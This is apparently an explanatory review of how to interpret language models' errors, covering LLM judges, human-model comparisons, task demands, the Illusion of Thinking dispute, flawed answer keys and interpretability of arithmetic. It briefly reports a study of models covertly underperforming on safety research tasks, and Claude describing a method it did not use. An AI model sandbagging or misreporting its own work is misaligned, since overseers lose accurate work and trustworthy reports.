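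The shared failures may also have come from the answer key, since a key that leaves out a good action can cause several competent systems to be marked wrong on the same item. In three of the simulated worlds, Li and colleagues calculated the best plans exactly and found that 5% to 42% of a system's actions marked wrong were as good as the official answer.

Even real errors of the same kind can have different causes. Li and colleagues created 1,200 situations in which four ordered rules determined the right action. Clef, a system built on Qwen3.8-27B, often acted on true facts that the rules did not mention, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. Another system, JEV, gained only 8 points from this, but it improved from 79% to 97% when the relevant facts appeared together at the end, so its main difficulty was collecting them from a long record. Qwen3.8-27B itself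 had the same difficulty as JEV, so a model and a system built on it can fail for different reasons.

Shared errors matter in practice because evaluators often use one model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge written answers. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. A model can therefore get a higher grade because it resembles the judge.

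Choosing a judge from a different model family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true, and calculated how often both accepted a false one:

rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When the researchers read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, this difference would lower shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the actual data, shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but they rose slightly when the researchers read the internal activity another way. A more accurate judge would usually help more than a less related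 one.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

Researchers sometimes treat errors that a model shares with people as a sign that it reasons. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested 120 people and eight language models on abductive reasoning, or choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of the 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible events in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible events are that Alec's phone rang during a performance, which is the better explanation, and that he jumped up in front of everyone.

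People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. After Arthur controlled for item length, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did, across all items. People also took longer on the items where reasoning models wrote more.

Arthur argues that these results count against memorization. A model that had memorized the answers should get nearly everything right, and its few errors should be unrelated to what people find difficult. This is a good argument against memorization of the whole test, but a weaker one against partial contamination. If a model had memorized half of the answers and worked out the rest, its errors would all be on the items it worked out, and those errors could still follow what people find difficult. Arthur acknowledges that the models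 may have seen the items in training, which could have inflated their scores.

Ruling out memorization would not show that the systems reason, either, because people and models may rely on the same cues. A person or model that chose whichever event seemed more closely associated with the ending would do well on some stories and badly on others. Suggestive words can provide this shortcut even in abductive problems, though Arthur argues that these problems offer none because nothing in their form reveals the answer or the difficulty.

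The test's makers removed some of these cues by using BERT to select pairs of explanations that were hard to tell apart, and Arthur kept only pairs that differed in length by at most one word. More capable models could still use cues that BERT missed. To check, an experimenter could have people rate how closely each explanation is associated with the words of the story, without asking which is correct. If those ratings predicted the errors of both people and models, a shared cue would explain the errors better than shared reasoning would.

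The 47.8% figure is also less informative than it looks. Since people averaged 78.8% overall, R1 must have missed only about 17 of the 160 items. People did no better than guessing on the items R1 missed, but if every one of those items had contained a strong lure, human accuracy would have been well below 50%. The average may combine a few misleading items with a few easy ones, or some of the items may have two defensible answers.

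People and models do not always find the same things hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared them on everyday problems in 19 categories and found a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to mistakes by the participants rather than flaws in the questions. These results compare whole categories, so they don't contradict Arthur's comparison of items within one task, but they do show that a model can be good at something without sharing people's difficulties with it. Where the difficulties do match, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes the errors to pattern matching by both people and models, which is the opposite of Arthur's conclusion.

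### Abilities and human habits

A human pattern is a sign of competence only if a good solver would show it too. Fernandez and colleagues therefore divided the signatures in their browser experiments into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that an ideal solver would also show, so a model that lacks it performs worse. A bias is a departure from ideal behavior, or a preference that no standard requires, and a model without it may do as well as people or better.

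One experiment is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The model's opponent cooperates at first and then copies the model's previous move. Over 15 rounds, the model scores highest by cooperating in every round but the last. Cooperating after the opponent cooperates therefore counts as a capacity. Retaliating after the opponent defects counts as a bias, because it prolongs the conflict and loses points.

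Researchers tested four models repeatedly. In sessions with enough data, the models showed capacity signatures in 31% of testable cases and bias signatures in 66%. Every testable session showed a preference for saving more lives in moral dilemmas, but none of 32 sessions showed the sensible habit of staying longer at a food source when the next one is harder to reach. A single score for human likeness would have combined the two kinds of signature and made the models seem more capable than they were.

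The models were inexpensive, and the browser software limited what they could do. For example, it showed them still screenshots, which make it hard to judge how dots move. Leaving out signatures based on response times raised the capacity figure only to 36%, so slow responses were not the main reason for the gap.

### From matching errors to a matching mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to a common argument in cognitive science. Its premise is that if a model's behavior correlates with people's, the model does what people do. Researchers then find a correlation and conclude that the model does what people do. Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the premise, because researchers don't accept what follows from it. When tiny changes to a photograph make a network label a panda as a gibbon, researchers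 usually say that the network needs improvement, not that its behavior never correlated with people's. A more defensible premise is that a model that does what people do will behave like them. But inferring the mechanism from the behavior then commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like inferring rain from a wet street.

Matching errors can be evidence of a shared mechanism without proving it, just as a wet street is evidence of rain. By the law of likelihood, they support a shared mechanism to the extent that the match would be less probable under other mechanisms. Guest and Martin agree that deductive rules are the wrong tool for such problems. Their objection to inferring a shared mechanism is strongest when many different mechanisms could easily produce the same errors.

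Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, illustrate this with a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly though the two work in entirely different ways. They therefore want researchers to change one feature at a time and test whether networks and people respond alike. They criticize Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to brains and behavior, for averaging across such changes. Some of its data come from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much networks rely on shape, but Brain-Score combines the results of both conditions, which removes the comparison. A 2026 blog post, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, takes up their call for "severe" tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant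 way.

Several researchers replied in defense of the networks. Schrimpf, who led the development of Brain-Score, and several co-authors complained that the critics disputed the leading models without offering alternatives. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, described networks as a language for stating many hypotheses, which implies that the failure of one network does not refute them all. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, argued that researchers should want both prediction and explanation, and that networks often overcome their current limitations. These are good reasons to keep studying networks, but they don't show that matching errors are sufficient evidence of a shared mechanism.

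The same dispute arose over Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They presented it in 2025 as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behavior without cognition and argues that the same approach would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people.

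Centaur's errors resemble people's. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages, where a further choice may bring a reward. Some people plan by considering where each first choice will probably lead. Others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, which works less well, and many do a bit of both. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges that Centaur reproduces this mixture, but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. That objection is not decisive, because a network can learn a procedure that nobody built into it, but the matching behavior doesn't show whether Centaur learned to plan.

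Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people's choices, including the bad ones, so we should expect it to make similar errors whatever mechanism it learned. The match between its errors and people's is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training rewarded correct answers, so its overlap with human errors is more informative, although R1 also learned from human writing.

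A model might take a shortcut by ignoring the task and continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices. Someone who has picked the same slot machine nine times will probably pick it again, and a model can predict this without knowing what the machines pay. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states the strongest version of this hypothesis, which is that the earlier choices already contain all the available information about the next one, so the instructions, options and rewards add nothing. Earlier tests covered only four experiments each. This paper covers 32, and separately removes the instructions, masks the content of the task, or leaves only the earlier choices.

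If Centaur predicted people's choices just as well from their earlier choices alone, its success would not be evidence that it understood the task. If it did worse, that would show that it used the other information, but not that it used it as people do. The first trial of an experiment is a useful test because there are no earlier choices to predict from. An experimenter could reverse the instructions on that trial, for example by asking for the option that pays least, and check whether Centaur's predictions change as people's choices do.

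## When does a failure belong to the test and not to the model?

In one test of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't track it. According to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, later research found that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

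The container created an auxiliary demand. To succeed, a dog had to remember the reward and also ignore a distraction, and the experimenters saw only whether it did both.

Infants may also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability it is meant to measure. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and inferred that they don't know it still exists. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that many later psychologists disagree, suggesting that babies may forget to search or may be unable to coordinate the movements. Each explanation needs its own test. For example, if a baby can get a toy from under a transparent cover but not from under a cloth, poor coordination doesn't explain the failure.

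Suppose a puzzle requires a model to read a picture and then reason about it, and a mistake in either part makes the answer wrong. One model reads 40% of the pictures correctly and reasons correctly 95% of the time. Another reads 95% correctly and reasons correctly 40% of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, both models score 38%. When the experimenter describes the pictures in words, the first model should score 95% and the second 40%. Describing the pictures removes a demand to see whether the model still fails, whereas a transfer test removes a cue to see whether it still succeeds.

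### Grammar, sums and pictures

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish between removing a demand and making a test easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while rewriting the same sums as word problems changes its demands.

One study tested the grammatical knowledge of 13 language models with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". It used two methods, asking the model which sentence was more correct and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The models generally did better by the second method, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. Some models did little better than chance when asked the question. None had been trained to follow instructions, so they may have had trouble with the question rather than the grammar.

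Guessing gives 50% by either method, so this comparison is fair. It is less fair for another of Hu and Frank's tests, which used puzzles like the one about the potato and the camera. In the version with fewer demands, a model succeeded if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Guessing would succeed half the time in that version, but rarely when a model has to write its own answer. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave unrelated answers higher probabilities than both, so their successes are poor evidence that they could solve the puzzles.

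Removing a demand from a test can also make a shortcut possible. "That chairs" is a rare pair of words, so a model could reject it just by knowing which words usually appear together. Sentences with the words that must agree far apart would test grammar better.

Large sums can go wrong because of the way models take in numbers. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens, and a number such as 100 may be a single token. Suppose a program splits numbers into three-digit tokens, starting from the left. Then 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567. The final tokens are 7 and 567, so the columns don't line up for addition. Starting from the right splits the longer number into 1, 234 and 567, which lines up with 234 and 567.

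According to Voudouris and colleagues, *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that grouping digits from the right greatly improves models' arithmetic. They conclude that the models can do arithmetic but that the usual grouping gets in the way. This explains the errors that disappeared well, but it may not explain those that remained. The usual grouping is also part of the product, so the errors count fully against the claim that a model correctly adds numbers as people type them, even though they are weak evidence against the claim that it has learned to add.

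Showing the grids as images instead of digits caused much larger losses in ConceptARC, the grid puzzles for which Beger and colleagues also collected the models' stated rules. This happened even though the models could run Python code in both cases.

| Model | Right grid, from digits | Right grid, from images | Stated the intended rule, from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
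| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Gemini stated the intended rule for nearly a quarter of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 6%, so on at least 18% of the puzzles it described the rule correctly and still got the grid wrong. Beger and colleagues found that models had trouble judging the size of a grid from an image, and a grid of the wrong size is a wrong answer even if the model has found the rule. When o3 couldn't use Python to run image-processing software, it got only 5.6% of the grids right.

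The stated rules probably understate what the models could do. o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the puzzles when they were given as digits, compared with 40% when they were given as images. Misreading a picture can keep a model from finding the rule as well as from applying it.

### Two anthropocentric biases

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily take a model's failure as evidence that it lacks an ability, but seldom take its success as evidence that it has one. They suspect that efforts to avoid treating models as human have led researchers to make the opposite mistake. They call this mistake anthropocentric bias and distinguish two forms of it.

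Auxiliary oversight is the tendency to overlook causes of failure other than a missing ability. It often comes from assuming that whatever is easy for people is easy for a model. One example is a study by Lakretz and colleagues, in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The sentences still required the same grammar, so this is good evidence that the original comparison was unfair.

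A model may also fail because it has too little computation for a problem. Millière and Rathkopf gave an experimental model a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model can refine its internal state several times before it answers. It favored "jars" after a few rounds but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A model can also fail when memorized answers interfere with a sound general method inside the network.

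The second bias is mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. To show that a critic has this bias, a defender needs evidence that the method works across the full range of cases the claim covers. Claude's ConceptARC rule about the second-smallest color code would not work across that range, so rejecting it isn't chauvinism. It is also fair to ask how a model solves a puzzle when the claim is specifically about humanlike reasoning, as it was for Beger and colleagues.

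A model's defender could blame any failure on some auxiliary demand, and then no test could count against the model. Millière and Rathkopf limit this by requiring that a demand both lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability. An experimenter can check the first condition by removing the demand. The second requires judgment, and the dispute over letter puzzles with new alphabets partly depends on it. Webb and colleagues treat counting positions in the alphabet as separate from analogy. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

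A model may also do worse work than it could, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The dispute that followed was mostly about two of them.

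In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is also there. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

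On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but all the models' accuracy fell to about zero by around eight to ten disks. On River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which take 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

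Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. The original experiment included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Every model scored zero on them, as an ideal solver would have.

Lawsen also argued that the full solutions to larger Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows about 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size. Lawsen suggested that models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quoted one output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

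The errors can help decide between these explanations. A model that stops to save space leaves a short list of legal moves, while one that loses track makes an illegal move. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first failure typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. That is far too early for a lack of space to be the cause. To rule out that the model chose to stop, an experimenter would also have to count illegal moves separately from lists that ended early.

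The revision left out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues kept their conclusion because most of the failures began at smaller sizes.

### Many small errors or a collapse of reasoning?

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. If the model gets each move of a puzzle right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 0.99 raised to the number of moves.

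Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits real models poorly, because errors at different steps are not independent. They assume instead that small errors build up inside the network as the task gets longer, and that the answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has one parameter, r, for the amount of noise and another for the number of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When there are two such directions, it reduces to

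accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table applies both formulas to the Tower of Hanoi, with an invented value of 0.0001 for r.

| Disks | Moves | 1% chance of error at each move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 1% |

Accuracy collapses in both columns, although the imagined model is the same at six disks and at eight. Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. They tested it on eight repetitive tasks with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

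When Shojaee and colleagues included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks, which also suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps, not finding a method. Another result is harder to explain by a constant error rate. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and giving it the current position with each request. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. So output length was not the whole problem, at least for this model, though the study ran only ten trials at each size.

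They also repeated River Crossing with solvable puzzles only. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, a solver can probably repeat one simple pattern, so this is only modest evidence of planning, but it does show that a model can sometimes get a long answer right. Gemini also had little difficulty with a boat for two, the condition in which the Apple team's models had failed with three pairs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) avoided unsolvable puzzles by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

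Lawsen had found another way to avoid the long list of moves, which was to ask several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Asking for a program removes the need to carry out 32,767 moves, but it allows a shortcut, because a model may have seen the standard program many times in training. A variant of the puzzle with no well-known program would be a better test.

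Later results show more clearly how much depends on execution. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave frontier models long problems about circuits. The models got 1% right on their own and 88% when they could write and run code. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Models working alone had failed after five or six disks, so this success should be attributed to the system as a whole.

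Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools because a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown an understanding of calculus. That is a good reason to ban tools when the claim is about unaided reasoning. But if the claim is that a model can work out what to compute, making it carry out thousands of steps by hand adds an auxiliary demand. The impossible River Crossing puzzles were mistakes in the test. The Hanoi failures were mostly real, but they are better evidence that these 2025 models couldn't carry out long procedures reliably than that they couldn't reason.

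### Mistakes in the marking

Sometimes the model's answer is right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose a model's answers match the key on 45 of 50 physics problems, and a recheck shows that the model was right and the key wrong on four of the other five. The model's score rises from 90% to 98%. Anyone who had looked for a pattern in the five apparent errors would mostly have been studying mistakes in the key.

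Examiners usually recheck the answers that disagree with the key, which can only raise a model's score. An answer can also match a key that is wrong, especially if the model and the key's author made the same mistake. To get an unbiased estimate, examiners should also recheck some of the answers marked right.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark asks models to fix problems in real programs and uses automatic tests to decide whether each fix works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) recounts that OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Together, these faults can count against the more competent model. If a test accepts only a fix that closely resembles the original programmer's, a model that remembers the original will pass, while one that solves the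 problem its own way may fail.

A test's setup can matter as much as its answer key. Suppose a model scores 70% on the standard setup of a reasoning test and 100% on a setup adapted to that model. Its failures on the standard setup then don't show that the tasks were beyond it.

Whether the 100% measures the model's own ability depends on what the adapted setup changed. If it only presented the same information in a form the model handles better, it removed an auxiliary demand. If it also kept track of what the model had already tried, it may have done part of the reasoning. A rival model that scores 80% on the standard setup is ahead on that setup, but comparing its 80% with the 100% would be unfair unless the rival also had a setup adapted to it.

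## Do the model's internals confirm what its errors suggest?

Pfungst worked out what Clever Hans was following without examining the horse's brain. Researchers who have a language model's parameters can record every number the model computes while answering a question, then rerun the question with some of those numbers changed. If a model's errors suggest that it ignores a piece of information, researchers can look for that information inside the model and see whether changing it changes the answer.

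Researchers have three main techniques for examining a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Patching replaces the activity of one part of the model with the activity that part had on a different question, and ablation switches a part off. Both can show that a part affects the answer.

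All three require access to the parameters. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the companies behind many leading systems don't release their parameters, so outsiders can study those systems only through their behavior. Most of the evidence about internals therefore comes from smaller models.

### Where additions go wrong

People who add on paper work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look ahead by only one digit. Such a model would correctly start the answer to 147 + 293 with 4, because the middle digits add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add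 up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. Looking ahead one digit doesn't reach the units, so the model can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

One study tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that write one digit at a time, on five sets of 100 sums. The models did well on the three sets where the middle digits determine the carry, and had trouble with the two where the middle digits add up to 9. One of those two sets had no carries at all, as in 256 + 142, so carrying itself was not the difficulty.

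Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activity as they produced the first digit. The probes read the middle digit of the answer much better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models therefore had little information about the units digit when they needed it, as their errors had suggested.

The agreement in overall accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model looking one digit ahead should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the correct prediction for random digits is about 95%. The models scored higher than that in three of four tests, which suggests that they had some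 information about the units.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain such errors differently. On their account, the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. For the first digit of a three-digit sum, this is

carry estimate = (sum of middle digits ÷ 10) + (sum of units digits ÷ 100)

and rounding it down gives the true carry. For 147 + 255, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's internal version is slightly noisy, it may fall below 1 and the model will miss the carry. Errors should therefore cluster where the estimate is close to a whole number. They did so when Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems, and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates well.

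When the middle digits add up to 9, the estimate always lies between 0.90 and 1.08, so both explanations predict trouble on the same kind of sum. Particular sums can still distinguish them. The table uses Wen and colleagues' noise level, which comes from a different model and longer sums, so its last column is only an illustration.

| Sum | Carry estimate | First-digit errors if the model looks one digit ahead | First-digit errors if the estimate is noisy |
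|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 341 + 250 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 344 + 255 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 361 + 240 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

Sums like 341 + 250 and 361 + 240 would best distinguish the two explanations, because the explanations make nearly opposite predictions about them. Each explanation may also be right about the models its authors studied.

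Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's activity toward a higher or lower carry, and the digit it favored changed accordingly. Wrong answers near the threshold flipped after a smaller push than right answers far from it, as expected if the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, though they report this test for only one group of sums. In another test, they used probes to read the column sum and the carry, and recomputed each digit from the two. When they replaced the probe's carry with the true one, 96.0% of the digits were right, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the column sum instead. The carry was therefore the larger source of error, which fits with most of the model's wrong digits being off by one.

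### Rules of thumb

Some models add without anything that looks like carrying. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B and three other models that read and write a number such as 158 as a single token. In Llama, about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and others might respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little support for 158, together making it the most likely answer.

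Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They tested this by switching off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the heuristic covered, and by less on other problems.

The wrong answers fit this mechanism less clearly. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that the model might fail because too few heuristics apply to a problem, or because the heuristics give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. More of the neurons applied to the problems it got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. The right answer had slightly less support on those problems, which favors the second. But the researchers had located the neurons using only problems the model solved, so they may have missed the parts of the model that cause errors.

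Looking at which wrong numbers the model wrote would help. If the heuristics for range and evenness outweigh the others, wrong answers to 226 − 68 should often be even numbers between 150 and 180, such as 156 or 168. The neurons for those heuristics should also support the wrong number the model wrote.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and works out the last digit along another, then combines them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

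Two such paths should produce recognizable mistakes. If the rough estimate is off by ten, the answer will be 85 or 105, with the correct last digit. Someone who forgets to carry will also write 85, but has no particular reason to write 105. Anthropic traced a correct answer, so this example doesn't test the prediction. The company also says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

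### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan combined error analysis with changes to a model's internals. They asked 142 people and 46 language models to complete short everyday scenes by choosing between two options. In one scene, the soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on. People and models usually answered, correctly, that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, they often still chose "warmer".

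The 433 questions covered 11 kinds of everyday knowledge and asked for either the outcome of an event or its cause. People answered 71% correctly. Small changes that shouldn't matter affected both people and models. For example, if something is north of Ali, it is still north after Ali turns around. People answered 64% of such questions correctly when the thing was far away, like a city, but 58% when it was nearby, like a painting.

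Google's Gemma 4 12B matched the human results most closely. It averaged only 61% accuracy, but its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people, and their results were less humanlike because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group to see whether people had just been careless, repeating the questions that each person had missed. They give the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. People tended to make the same mistake again and wrote justifications for it. The researchers estimate that an initial error made a second one 3.8 times as likely, but they describe repeating only the missed questions, so it is unclear what the comparison was.

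In a follow-up that changed only the object, 79% of people recognized that coffee on the table would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. Fewer than 1% said the same about stew. Guessing would have given 50%, so nearly everyone must have had the same reason for choosing "warmer". They may have assumed that the story mentions the stove because Ali is about to heat the stew. That is a sensible way to read a story, and it would lead people to repeat and defend their answers. An experimenter could check this by adding to the story that the stew stays on the table.

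Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Suppose the question begins "The painting is North of Ali". They replaced each head's activity with its activity from a sentence where the answer changes ("The painting is South of Ali") and from one where it doesn't ("The mountain is North of Ali"). A head counts as structure-sensitive if the first replacement had more effect, and content-sensitive if the second did.

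The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than that of the structure-sensitive heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the model's answers and people's quickly, while switching off the structure-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. This result held across the 15 models analyzed this way. The paper concludes that these models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people also rely heavily on pattern matching.

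This is better evidence than shared errors alone, but inferring the models' strategy from their heads has two problems. First, switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, and these heads tend to sit earlier in the network, where damage affects everything that follows. The models may have become less like people because they were more badly damaged. To rule this out, the researchers could switch off enough heads of each kind to lower accuracy by the same amount, then compare how closely the models match people. Second, patching one head with "mountain" while the rest of the model is processing "painting" creates a conflict, which could disturb even a model that reasons properly, since it still has to keep track of which object is where.

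The conclusion about people is even less secure, because nobody altered anything in a person's brain. It depends on inferring similar causes from similar errors, which Guest and Martin criticize.

### Two readings of human-like errors

Arthur's study of abductive reasoning treated the errors that people and models share as a sign of reasoning, while Studdiford and Lupyan treat them as a sign of pattern matching. In both studies, reasoning models also wrote more on questions that people found harder. Studdiford and Lupyan found this for DeepSeek-R1 even after controlling for topic, question format and another model's answers. But people and models could share difficulties because they reason with similar limits or because the same associations mislead them, so neither finding shows which explanation is right.

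Pairs of questions that need the same reasoning but differ in content can help show whether errors come from pattern matching. The coffee question takes no more steps than the stew question, so a subject who ignores irrelevant content should find them equally hard. Studdiford and Lupyan found large differences within such pairs, whereas each of Arthur's items used a different story. For everyday questions like these, the evidence suggests that pattern matching causes many of the shared errors, apart from those that come from a reasonable reading of the story.

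Studdiford and Lupyan found structure-sensitive heads in the models, and they accept that a person who makes one of these mistakes can step back and recognize it. The mistakes therefore don't show that people or models are unable to reason.

The strongest models make fewer of these mistakes, so researchers can learn less about them from the shared errors. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models still match patterns but have learned to do it in ways better suited to the task. They did not inspect the models' internals. DeepSeek has published R1's parameters, so researchers could run the same tests on it. If R1 answers the stew question correctly, it would be useful to switch off its structure-sensitive heads and see whether it then answers "warmer".

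### Systems with a known strategy

To measure how well errors reveal a strategy, researchers need subjects whose strategy they already know. LeGris and colleagues wrote their own faulty grid-puzzle programs and recovered about two-thirds of them from the wrong answers.

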